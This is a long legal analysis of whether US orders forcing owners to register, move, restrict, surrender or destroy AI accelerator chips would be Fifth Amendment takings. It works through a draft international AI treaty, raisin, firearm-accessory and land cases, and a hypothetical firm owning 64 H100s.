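# Property rights and compensation when governments compel the registration or retirement of AI chips

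## What chip rules would demand of owners, and what the Takings Clause says

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. The best-known kind is Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Some proposals for governing AI would have a government order existing owners of these chips to register them, admit inspectors, restrict what the chips do, move them elsewhere or give them up. In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay owners when it takes their private property for public use. A chip owner could argue that such an order is a taking even if the government calls it safety regulation. No court has ruled on an order of this kind, so the best available guidance comes from decisions about other property.

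### Chips and their owners

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the advanced processors inside them. Large cloud companies and AI developers own most of the chips and keep them in a fairly small number of very large data centers, while start-ups, universities and research groups own smaller clusters. Private individuals own few of the chips, since even a modest cluster costs as much as a house.

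This concentration is one reason people who want to control AI development often focus on hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and open research questions, points out that training advanced AI takes many chips, large collections of chips are detectable, chips are easy to count, and few firms supply them.

Chip controls need not affect chips that people already own. For example, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "compute reserve," in which a government or group of governments would acquire newly made chips and then resell them, or rent out time on them, at a pace it chose.

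Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their full draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress toward AI far more capable than people, and it covers chips already in private hands. They argue that these chips would matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They think voluntary registration would not be enough because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors also cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had earlier described the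 same sequence of locating chips once, through declarations and physical inspection or by watching the factories, and then tracking them with cameras or on-chip location checks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how many chips would escape a quick search as an open question.

A rule that covered only new chips would be much easier to defend in court. The draft says AI chips typically last only a few years, so such a rule would cover most of the working stock before long, and everyone subject to it would have bought their chips knowing about it. A retroactive rule, meaning one that binds chips bought lawfully before the rule existed, changes the terms of a purchase already made. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think waiting is too dangerous. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year,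 so a cluster too small to matter now could matter soon. If they are right, the case for acting quickly is strong, but it doesn't settle whether owners or taxpayers should pay.

### The range of demands

Schemes for existing chips differ mostly in how much control the owner loses. The table lists them from the lightest demand to the heaviest, with the closest provision of the draft treaty beside each.

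| Demand | What the owner must do | Nearest provision in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Report where the chips are, how many, and of what type | A national register within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Admit inspectors | Let officials count and watch the chips | Continuous on-site checks, which may include resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras |
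| Fit a device | Accept hardware or software that reports on a chip or can disable it | On-chip mechanisms, including retrofits and remote deactivation |
| Limit use | Give up some kinds of work, or run the chips more slowly | A ban on the largest training runs; possible caps on speed, networking and numerical precision; power-off where checks fall short |
| Move | Send the chips to a monitored site | Consolidation within 120 days |
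| Surrender | Hand over the chips and title to them | No compulsory version; governments may offer to buy |
| Destroy | Give up the chips for destruction | Certified destruction, for broken or surplus chips only |

The ordering is rough, since a device that lets officials switch off a chip remotely may cost its owner more than moving the chip to another building would.

Two definitions determine who is covered. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. A "covered chip cluster" is any set or network of chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building are enough. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to spare hobbyists and partly because that many chips would need about two years to complete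 a training run of the size their treaty prohibits. They expect that the treaty's technical body might have to lower the threshold, perhaps to eight, which would cover owners who had thought they were exempt.

Article V of the draft, on consolidation, gives each country 120 days to locate every covered cluster in its territory, register it and move it to a facility declared to that technical body. Splitting a cluster into smaller lots to get under the threshold would be a violation. Any transfer of chips would need approval and at least 14 days' notice, with a presumption in favor of sales within and between member countries. Broken, defective and surplus chips would count as working chips until the technical body had certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission, so even scrap would be worth less to its owner.

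The treaty would leave working chips intact. Scher and colleagues considered destroying them, so that a government breaking the treaty would need longer to build a dangerous system. They concluded that, if monitoring works, the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips' other uses.

Owners would also keep title to their chips. Large data centers could keep operating where they are, under their current owners but with monitoring. Smaller collections of chips might have to move to larger sites, and their owners would then use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this especially burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. That seems too quick, because a firm that buys its own servers has often decided against the cloud for a reason, such as cost or confidential data, and compulsory relocation would override that decision.

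A treaty of this kind binds governments, so it would affect American owners only through domestic law, much as Congress applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies through a 1998 act. Owners would then bring any claim for compensation against the United States. The government could not use the treaty as a defense, because a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution's limits.

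### The 64-chip owner

Suppose a US firm lawfully bought 64 H100 chips in 2024. It might be a start-up that trains medical-imaging models or an engineering company that runs simulations. Its chips fill eight standard servers. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each, so the firm's chips are worth roughly $2 million.

The firm is small next to the largest data centers, which hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, but it owns four times the draft's threshold. The draft's assumptions about speed and utilization show why it would cover a firm this small. The draft bans training above 10^24 operations, which would take 16 chips about two years and 64 chips about six months.

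Under the draft, the firm would have to report its cluster to the domestic authorities on the first day. Finding owners who fail to report would take longer. Article V sets a deadline of 120 days for all covered clusters, but the implementation plan in the same paper allows up to two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, which leave little trace in satellite images or power records. Once the firm was registered, its servers would go to a monitored site, since the plan calls for relocating clusters of fewer than 1,000. The firm would still own the servers and could log in to run permitted work, including existing AI models. It could not divide the chips among four offices to escape the rules, and if the technical body lost confidence that it could verify what the chips were doing, they would have to be switched off.

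### What is law in December 2026

None of this binds an American chip owner today. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and no federal law in force in early December 2026 appears to require domestic owners to register AI chips, move them or hand them over. Federal controls on these chips mainly concern exports. In November, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on exports, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

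Two related bills in Congress would place no new requirements on a firm that keeps 64 chips in the United States and builds no frontier models. The Chip Security Act, which negotiators may fold into the annual defense bill, would require ways to verify the location of advanced chips, but the committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) applies to chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) says the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the technical means to shut them down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported that in late November the bill's sponsor still hoped to pass it before the session ended.

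The government can also obtain chips without taking them from current owners. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argued that this 1950 statute allows the president to buy GPUs for a public computing service and to make chipmakers fill government orders before those of other customers. This is a kind of compulsion, but it falls on sellers, who are paid. Funding limits such purchases. The Act's standing fund is capped at $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriation. At $31,000 a chip, that would buy about 24,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the number in one of the largest data centers.

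Lawyers have written very little about takings and chips. Scher and colleagues remark in passing that centralizing chips in the United States "might run through the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause." *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks that free speech, administrative law, due process and equal protection pose for restrictions on AI models and research. It acknowledges that the government might owe compensation for blocking a model's release, but says that a "Takings Clause analysis is beyond the scope of this paper."

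Related takings disputes have drawn more attention. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) discusses a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a California law that makes developers publish general information about their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without payment. A federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that any trade secret was at risk, and the company appealed. *TakeTok*, a student comment, concludes that the government does not have to pay when it bans a foreign web service such as TikTok. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, has published a takings argument about expropriating AI companies. These disputes concern secrets, services or whole firms, not chips. But the xAI suit shows that at least one AI company is willing to plead the Takings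 Clause, and an order against chips would give such companies a more tangible loss to claim.

### The text and purpose of the Takings Clause

The Clause is the last part of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." It also binds the states, a rule courts usually trace to *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad Co. v. City of Chicago* (1897). A state that ordered chip owners to surrender their hardware would therefore be subject to the same compensation requirement as Congress.

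Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use without the owner's consent. The Takings Clause presupposes this power and requires payment when the government uses it. The remark by Scher and colleagues blurs the difference between the power and the payment requirement a little. Because the Clause grants no authority itself, Congress would have to base a chip program on another power, most likely its power over interstate commerce, and the Clause would then determine whether owners get paid. Eminent domain is also an awkward fit for their plan because it normally transfers ownership, which the plan would leave unchanged. If moving the 64 chips to a monitored site is a taking, it must be because the firm has lost possession or control of them.

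Commentators disagree about the words "for public use." Most read them as a limit on purpose, so the government may not condemn one person's property for another's private benefit. The Supreme Court reads that limit loosely, most famously in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), and a program meant to prevent a catastrophe would almost certainly pass. Merrill, in *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"*, argues that the phrase instead identifies when the government must pay, whether or not it formally condemns the property. If so, an order to destroy a chip may not take it for public use at all, because nobody uses the chip afterward.

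In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said the Takings Clause keeps the government from forcing a few people to bear burdens that, "in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public as a whole." This is the Court's best-known account of the Clause's purpose, and Justia's *Just Compensation* quotes it near the start of its annotations. In that case, a shipbuilder had defaulted on a contract to build boats for the Navy, and the government took over the unfinished hulls. Unpaid suppliers held liens on the hulls under Maine law, but the liens became worthless because nobody can enforce a lien against the United States. The Court held that the government had taken the suppliers' property.

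Chip owners would rely heavily on that sentence. They would argue that if a halt to dangerous AI development protects everyone, the bill should not go to whoever happened to buy processors in 2024. The government has a serious answer, which is that it routinely regulates hazardous things at their owners' expense under its general authority over health, safety and welfare (the police power). On that view, the government is requiring owners to stop contributing to a risk, not shifting a public burden onto them. *Armstrong* gives no test for telling the two situations apart. The distinction is even harder to draw for a firm like the 64-chip owner, whose imaging models endanger nobody and whose chips matter only because of what someone else could do with them.

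### Whether property was taken, and what is owed

A claim under the Takings Clause depends on whether the government took property and, if it did, how much it owes. With chips, the dispute would be over whether the government took them, because a server that a firm has bought and keeps in its own building is clearly property. By contrast, Musser notes that courts have cast doubt on whether patents count as property under the Clause, and that trade secrets count because of a 1984 decision, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which some scholars still criticize.

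In a physical taking, the government seizes or occupies property, or gives someone else the right to do so, and it generally has to pay, whatever its purpose. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts it so severely that courts treat it as taken. The Supreme Court recognized regulatory takings in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922). Some cases fall under a per se rule, in which one feature of the government's act is enough to establish a taking, without any balancing. Musser's example is a regulation that eliminates all economically beneficial use of property. Courts judge most other regulations by the balancing test of *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's economic loss, the owner's investment-backed expectations (what a buyer could reasonably count on being allowed to do with the property when buying it)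 and the "character" of the government's action. Musser reasonably remarks that the meaning of "character" is often mysterious.

These categories do not follow the order of the table above. An order to hand over all 64 chips is the clearest physical taking. A ban on training leaves every chip in its rack, so the balancing test applies, even if training is most of what the firm does. Several demands that look milder are harder to classify. An inspector in the server room is physically on the firm's premises, a monitoring device is physically attached to its goods, and relocation puts the goods in someone else's building. Owners would argue that the strict rule for physical takings covers all of these, and the government would reply that it is only regulating how people use a dangerous technology. Most of what the Scher draft would do to a small owner is open to this dispute.

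Just compensation normally means fair market value on the date of the taking, so the classification could determine whether the owner of the 64 chips receives about $2 million or nothing. The $2 million is a placeholder based on a 2025 price. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint and warns that rising costs may price out researchers. Such scarcity supports the resale value of a two-year-old H100, while the arrival of faster chips lowers it.

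## Orders to hand over or destroy chips

A physical appropriation occurs when the government takes a thing from its owner, whether officials seize it, claim title to it or order the owner to deliver it. Under the per se rule for physical takings, the government must then pay compensation. An order to deliver AI chips to an agency is plainly a physical appropriation. An order to destroy them is a harder case because the owner loses just as much but the government ends up with nothing, and judges disagree about whether that is an appropriation.

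### The raisin reserve

The leading case on movable goods is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal committee could make raisin growers set aside part of their crop to keep prices stable. The committee took title to these reserve raisins and could sell them abroad, give them to charity or otherwise dispose of them. Growers received whatever proceeds remained after the committee covered its expenses and subsidized exporters. The committee demanded 47 percent of the crop in 2002–2003 and 30 percent the following year. Growers received less than the cost of growing the reserve raisins in one of those years and nothing in the other.

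Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew raisins and packed other growers' crops, refused to set any raisins aside and turned away the government trucks sent to collect them. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The Hornes argued that the demand was a taking without compensation, so they owed neither the fine nor the penalty.

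The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with the government. It reasoned that goods get less protection than land, that growers kept a stake in the proceeds, and that anyone who disliked the reserve could plant a different crop. The Supreme Court reversed, with eight of the nine justices agreeing that the reserve took the Hornes' property.

Chief Justice Roberts found nothing in the Takings Clause that treats goods differently from land. He traced the protection of goods to Magna Carta and the colonies, and noted that early Americans resented both armies' seizures of their property during the Revolutionary War. The government must pay, he wrote, "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home." He accepted that the government may regulate goods more heavily than land. *Lucas*, an earlier case about beachfront land, had suggested that a new rule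 might even make goods worthless without that counting as a taking. But the Court thought people do not expect the government to take away their goods any more than their land.

The growers had lost the rights to possess, use and dispose of the reserve raisins, and kept only the possibility of a payment whose amount depended on the committee. The U.S. Supreme Court still found a taking, and treated any such payment as part of the compensation due. An agency that collected the 64 chips, rented them out and sent the firm the net revenue would therefore still have taken them, though the revenue would reduce the compensation it owed.

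The government also argued that growers chose to be in the raisin business and could sell their grapes for juice or wine instead. The Court had rejected a similar argument in *Loretto*, where a landlord could have avoided an unwanted cable box by ceasing to be a landlord. Roberts wrote that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the seller gives up a constitutional right. A government taking chips could similarly argue that the firm can rent computing time from a cloud company, and that argument should fail for the same reason.

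The government could still rely on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in which the Court let a federal agency require pesticide makers to disclose trade secrets in return for permission to sell their products. Roberts distinguished that case partly because pesticides are dangerous and raisins "are a healthy snack," and he qualified his answer on market participation with "at least in this case." A government lawyer would argue that chips able to train dangerous AI are more like pesticides than raisins. That argument is probably weak, because Monsanto gave up information and received a license to sell, whereas a firm that delivers its whole cluster has nothing left for a license to cover.

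Justice Sotomayor, the only justice who found no taking in *Horne*, would have applied the per se rule only where the owner loses every property right. By the government's count, growers had received some money in 42 of the 49 years with a reserve, so she concluded that the rule did not apply. She also asked whether, under the majority's approach, an owner must lose 95 percent of the rights, 60 percent, or some other share. The majority didn't need to give a figure to decide the raisin case, and never did, but the same question arises when a ban leaves owners a few unattractive choices.

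*Horne* would govern any order to hand over part of a cluster. If Congress demanded 47 percent of every owner's chips for a national compute reserve, the 64-chip owner would lose 30 of them, worth about $930,000, and could argue that this was a per se taking, like the raisin requirement in *Horne*. But the Court conceded that a cap on raisin sales might cost growers just as much without being a per se taking, because the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends." The government will quote that line to defend rules that put chips out of use without collecting them.

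### Maryland's trigger devices

In April 2018, Maryland banned "rapid fire trigger activators," add-ons that make a gun fire faster. From October, anyone who possessed, sold or transferred one in the state faced up to three years in prison. The law let existing owners keep theirs if ATF, the federal firearms agency, authorized it, but ATF announced that it had no legal authority to process the applications. Owners were left to destroy their devices, throw them away, surrender them or send them to another state, and Maryland offered them no payment.

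A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and several neighboring states, ruled 2–1 against the owners in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020). Judge Thacker reasoned that the government had not appropriated the devices because owners did not have to give them to the government or anyone else. The only other per se rule that might have helped the owners was the one from *Lucas* for regulations that wipe out all value, and in her view it applied only to land. She reasoned that owners of goods should know that a new law may make their property worthless, and she could think of few goods more heavily regulated than these devices.

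Her last point would be weaker for chips. A firm that bought H100s in 2024 entered a market with strict export controls but no federal limits on keeping the chips in an American office. Her main point, that nobody received the devices, would apply equally to chips.

*Thacker* also left open whether the owners had a claim under the *Penn Central* balancing test, because they had argued only for a per se taking. A chip owner would do better to plead both a per se taking and a taking under *Penn Central*.

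Judge Richardson dissented. He saw a classic taking because Maryland had ended the owners' rights to possess, transport, donate, bequeath and sell their devices. The state would have had to pay if officials had gone from house to house collecting the devices, and he did not think it could avoid paying by making owners get rid of them under threat of prison. He contrasted *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling artifacts made with eagle feathers, because those owners could still keep the artifacts, move them or give them away. He also objected to the option of sending the devices out of state, since nobody should have to leave a state to enjoy a constitutional right.

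His best authority for the claim that a taking needs no transfer is *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Co.* (1871). A dam had flooded the plaintiff's land, and Wisconsin argued that nobody had taken it. The Supreme Court thought it would be a "very curious and unsatisfactory result" if the government could totally destroy property without paying because it had not formally acquired it. This is strong language, but the case is an imperfect match for an order to shred servers, because the floodwater came from outside and occupied the land, and the dam's operators benefited from putting it there, whereas nobody occupies a shredded server.

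One reason Thacker gave for rejecting a physical taking was that the Maryland law was "a regulation." This can't be right as a general test, since the raisin reserve in *Horne* was a regulation too. Richardson instead looked at what the owner actually lost, which seems better on that point. He may still have been wrong about the outcome, because *Horne* put so much stress on raisins physically passing to the government.

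### Magazines, and the value of having options

Several states ban large-capacity magazines, which typically hold more than ten rounds, without exempting existing owners. Owners who challenged these bans in court have generally lost, mainly because the laws give them alternatives to destroying the magazines.

The Third Circuit rejected a challenge to New Jersey's magazine law in 2018. The law let owners sell their magazines to someone who could lawfully have them, alter them to hold fewer rounds or, in some cases, register them. Richardson accepted the court's reasoning in his *Maryland Shall Issue* dissent but distinguished the New Jersey law because Maryland's owners had no such choices. So even the judge most sympathetic to owners seems to think giving them a real choice can prevent a per se taking.

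California's magazine owners did better at first. They could move their magazines out of the state, sell them to a licensed dealer or surrender them to the police, but a federal trial judge in *Duncan v. Becerra* (2017) still found a taking. He relied on a novel "hybrid" theory, because owners had lost possession as well as use. That ruling is no longer good guidance. In 2021 an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, reasoning that making owners sell, alter or destroy a dangerous item differs from confiscating raisins, which the Supreme Court had held to be a taking in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The Supreme Court vacated the panel's decision in 2022 for reconsideration under a new Second Amendment ruling, and the panel upheld the California law again in March 2025. The owners then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, including the takings question.

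The First Circuit reached the same result for Rhode Island's magazine ban in *Ocean State Tactical v. Rhode Island* (2024). Owners had 180 days to alter their magazines, sell them to a dealer or an out-of-state buyer, or hand them to the police. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

These cases apply to chips only if chip owners have similar options. A magazine altered to hold ten rounds is still usable, and a chip with a permanent cap on speed or networking might still run a small firm's simulations. An owner who could choose to alter a chip this way would find it hard to argue that the government had appropriated it, so the dispute would be about limits on its use.

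### Bump stocks and the older statute

The closest American parallel to a national order to surrender or destroy chips is a federal rule on bump stocks, which use a rifle's recoil to let the shooter fire rapidly without repeatedly pulling the trigger. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, ATF issued a rule classifying them as machine guns, which federal law had barred people from acquiring since 1986. Owners had 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or abandon them at an ATF office. They could sell them before the deadline, but the buyer would then have to destroy or abandon them.

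Roy McCutchen and a Kentucky gun shop destroyed their bump stocks and sued for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears large money claims against the United States. Judge Kaplan dismissed the case in *McCutchen v. United States* (2019), relying mainly on the government's police power. She also held that a rule requiring owners to destroy their property does not "take" it, even if they may surrender it to the government instead.

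The Federal Circuit, which reviews that court's decisions, reached the same result for a different reason in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). The machine-gun ban dated from 1986, before the devices existed, and the owners accepted, for the purposes of their claim, that ATF had interpreted it correctly. If that interpretation was correct, the ban had limited their title from the day they bought the devices, so they never had a right to keep them that the government could take.

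The owners pointed out that ATF had told manufacturers in ten letters between 2008 and 2017 that various bump stocks were legal. The judges were not persuaded, because ATF's public handbook warned that it could correct such letters. A court could reason the same way about a chip owner who relied on an agency's informal assurance.

In *McCutchen* the Federal Circuit expressly declined to decide whether an order to destroy goods can be a physical taking. No appellate court has therefore endorsed Kaplan's answer, and the Federal Circuit, which would hear any appeal by the 64-chip owner, could still rule either way.

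In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that premise, holding that bump stocks are not machine guns, and struck down the rule. If the 1986 ban never covered bump stocks, it could not have limited anyone's title to them. Two weeks later the Court also ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Federal Circuit had said that its conclusion would hold even if ATF's reading was only one of several reasonable ones, but agencies can no longer count on courts to accept a reading on that basis.

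The underlying principle still holds. A valid law that specifically forbids possession of a thing limits the title of anyone who acquires it afterward. This would help the government a great deal with chips bought after a ban. If Congress passed a statute in 2027 making it illegal to possess unregistered H100-class chips, people who bought such chips in 2028 would have little basis for claiming compensation.

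It does not help much against the 64-chip owner, who bought in 2024, when no federal statute specifically forbade an American firm to keep AI chips in the United States. The government might point to older laws that give the president broad powers over trade or emergencies. But the judges in *McCutchen* contrasted the machine-gun ban, which describes how a weapon works, with general statutes that authorize an agency to regulate later, and they cited an earlier decision that a statute of the general kind had not limited the owners' property right. A retroactive rule written today can't supply the limit either, because a legislature that simply declares an established property right gone has taken it.

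### What happened after *Cargill*

Another group of bump-stock owners, who had lost alongside McCutchen, got their case reopened in September 2024. The government again moved to dismiss, arguing that it had never seized anything. Judge Smith disagreed in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025). He noted that officials had formally demanded the Hornes' raisins under threat of penalties, without entering their property to carry the raisins off. He thought ATF had done the same when it threatened to prosecute owners who did not destroy or abandon their devices.

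He also rejected the government's claim that ATF had merely explained what the 1986 statute already required. If that were true, nearly every bump-stock owner in the country would have been committing a felony for years, but ATF had said that they had not.

A month later, in *Lane v. United States* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas allowed a similar claim over three bump stocks to proceed. The government argued that it had never required owners to transfer title. The judge found it enough, at that stage, that the rule forced the owner to surrender or destroy his devices without paying him.

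Slide Fire, which had controlled the American bump-stock market, has the largest claim. It says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks and values each at $350 to $1,200, which would put the total between about $30 million and $102 million. When its chief executive went to a Fort Worth warehouse to deal with 73,000 of the devices, an ATF agent told him that the agency would supervise their destruction but would not take possession of them. On June 5, 2026, Smith let the takings claim go ahead on those facts in a later ruling in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026). He also allowed claims over Slide Fire's patents and the cost of destroying the devices.

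The claim for destruction costs rests on a different legal theory, illegal exaction, under which people can recover money the government unlawfully made them spend. That theory worked for Slide Fire because the rule was invalid. If Congress had validly ordered the destruction, a chip owner would not have that claim and could seek payment only under the Takings Clause.

All three rulings come from trial judges who were deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so no bump-stock owner has yet won compensation through them. The government had also withdrawn its police-power defense in the reopened cases after *Cargill*. It would have no reason to do that when defending a valid chip statute, so chip owners should expect less favorable rulings than the bump-stock owners received. The bump-stock rulings are still useful on the narrower question of whether a demand to destroy property can count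 as a physical taking.

### The owner's argument, taken apart

An owner forced to destroy AI chips would argue roughly that the government has to pay for them, because the chips are property, destroying them ends every right in them, and ending every right in a thing is the same as appropriating it.

Someone who bought chips in 2024 can safely claim that they are property. Nobody disputed that Slide Fire's bump stocks were personal property, and servers are more clearly so. The government's best reply is the *McCutchen* argument that an older law had already limited the owner's title, but it has no such law to cite for chips in domestic use.

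Whether an order to destroy chips ends every property right in them depends on what it lets owners do before the deadline. The government would argue that a firm with 120 days' notice can still sell its chips, and that this right is worth money. Under Sotomayor's test from *Horne*, keeping that one right would defeat the per se claim. The Court did not adopt her test, but judges in the magazine cases still gave weight to a genuine chance to sell. The owner would answer that a right to sell means little if every buyer must destroy the chips too. Where the ban is national and has no exceptions, the owner is surely right. Scrap value makes little difference, and the draft treaty would restrict even that.

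The main dispute is whether losing every right to a chip amounts to appropriation. The government can argue that "taken" ordinarily implies that somebody ends up with the thing. Roberts called the raisin reserve a clear physical taking after noting that the raisins and title to them both passed to the committee, which then used the raisins for its own purposes. He also accepted that the Constitution may treat two measures differently even when they cost the owner the same amount. A state that wants the chips destroyed, and gets no computing power from them, has a fair argument that it is regulating and should face a balancing test at most.

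The owner would answer that the Clause protects owners from loss, and that the loss is no smaller when the government has no use for the property. The government's reading also creates an odd incentive. An agency that collected the chips and lent them to hospitals would owe about $2 million, while an agency that ordered the same chips shredded would owe nothing, even though shredding them would leave the public worse off. This is a good policy objection to the government's reading but a less decisive legal one, because some legal categories do create odd incentives at their boundaries, and the Court openly tolerated one in *Horne*.

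In his *Horne* concurrence, which no other justice joined, Justice Thomas argued that the government may take property only if it actually uses it or gives the public a legal right to use it. On that view, taking property to destroy it might be unconstitutional even with full payment. A court drawn to this view might decide that destruction is not a taking at all, simply to avoid making such programs impossible, and owners might then get no compensation.

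The owner's reading seems somewhat stronger when the government orders specific goods destroyed, leaves no lawful use or buyer for them, and sends officials to watch the destruction. The government then controls the chips as fully as if it had seized them and destroyed them itself. But Thacker and Kaplan both held otherwise, and neither decision was careless.

### Three orders to the 64-chip owner

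Suppose an agency orders the firm to deliver all 64 chips to a federal warehouse. Of the three orders, this is the most likely to be a taking, because it has every feature that mattered in *Horne*: a formal demand, specific goods, and a transfer to government control. This would be true even if the firm could rent cloud servers instead, or if the agency promised it a share of any later sale. The agency could not easily avoid paying by storing the chips unused, since the firm would lose them either way. The government should expect to pay unless it can show that the chips were too dangerous to require compensation.

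If the agency instead tells the firm to shred the chips while an inspector watches, the outcome is uncertain. The facts closely match what happened at Slide Fire's warehouse, so Smith would presumably let the claim proceed. Another judge of the same court could follow Kaplan, and the Federal Circuit has not yet chosen between them. An order that let the firm surrender its chips instead of shredding them would look more like the raisin demand, though the surrender option in the bump-stock rule did not persuade Kaplan. If a state gave the order, a federal court in Maryland or Virginia would have to follow *Maryland Shall Issue*, so the firm would probably lose its per se claim.

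The firm has the weakest per se takings claim if it may choose between exporting the chips, selling them to a licensed site and destroying them. The magazine cases favor the government because the firm can sell its chips and the government does not acquire them. The firm might answer that the Supreme Court refused to let the Hornes' alternatives excuse the raisin reserve. But the Hornes' alternative was to stop selling raisins, which gave them no choice over the raisins that the committee had already claimed, whereas the firm can choose what happens to the chips covered by the order.

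Much would depend on whether the firm could actually use those options. Maryland formally gave owners the option to register, but no agency would process the registrations. The option to sell to a licensed site would be similarly useless if no site had a license or none wanted two-year-old chips. The option to export also has limited value. When the firm bought its H100s in 2024, federal rules already barred it from sending them to China without a license, so it never had a free right to sell them there. Under a treaty, the remaining foreign buyers might be subject to the same restrictions as American ones.

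A sale at a low price is harder to classify. If licensed sites offered $10,000 a chip, the firm would collect $640,000 for hardware worth about $2 million. A court would probably still find no appropriation, because the firm had sold its property, even if unwillingly. The court would then have to decide under the *Penn Central* test whether a loss of more than $1.3 million was too much to impose on one owner.

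## Limits on use, forced relocation and temporary shutdowns

Most of the orders in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict, move or switch off chips without taking title to them. If a court does not treat such an order as a physical taking, the firm can still argue that the order wiped out the chips' value, which is automatically a taking if the property is land, or ask the court to weigh its loss under the *Penn Central* test. The rule for land probably doesn't extend to chips, and owners usually lose under *Penn Central*, so the government should win most disputes about limits on use. Its case is weaker for relocation and long shutdowns.

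### The total-loss rule

David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986 to build houses on. Two years later, the state banned permanent homes on that stretch of coast to protect the beach and dunes, and a trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is a taking, however good the state's reasons. The exception is for uses that the state's property and nuisance law already prohibited, because the owner never had a right to them. An owner whose land keeps even a little of its value generally has to rely on the balancing test.

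Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, treated goods differently. He wrote that states have traditionally had so much control over commercial dealings that owners of goods ought to know a new rule might make them worthless. Governments rely on this remark, but Scalia added that it holds at least for goods whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A dealer's stock of H100s fits that description. The 64-chip owner bought its chips to use them, so it can argue that the remark doesn't apply.

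That argument has merit but is probably not enough. Scalia based the total-loss rule on a "historical compact" about land, and the Fourth Circuit confined the rule to land when it upheld Maryland's ban on trigger devices. Few chip orders would also destroy all of a chip's value. An indefinite shutdown combined with a ban on selling would come closest.

### A railroad station and some eagle feathers

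The Penn Central company owned Grand Central Terminal in New York, which the city designated a landmark in 1967. The company then agreed to lease the space above the station to a developer for at least $3 million a year once an office tower was finished. The city's landmarks commission called a 55-story tower on top of the ornate station "nothing more than an aesthetic joke" and rejected both proposed designs.

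The Supreme Court found no taking. The company could keep using the building as it had for more than half a century, as a station with rented shops and offices, and it could transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites. The Court admitted that it had no set formula, and said it would weigh the owner's loss, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action in each case.

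A ban on training resembles the ban on Penn Central's tower because it blocks one profitable use and leaves others. But Penn Central had never built the tower, so it lost only a use it hoped for. A start-up that already trains medical-imaging models would lose an existing use, which gives it a better argument than Penn Central had. An engineering company that runs simulations would lose little.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the eagle-feather case that Judge Richardson contrasted with Maryland's ban, is more directly relevant because it concerned goods. The traders who sued could no longer sell even artifacts made before the law protected the birds, and selling was the artifacts' most profitable use. The Court still found no taking, and added that owners who kept their artifacts might charge people to see them. It called lost future profits a "slender reed" for a takings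 claim. By that standard, an owner who may still run trained models on every chip has lost less than the traders did.

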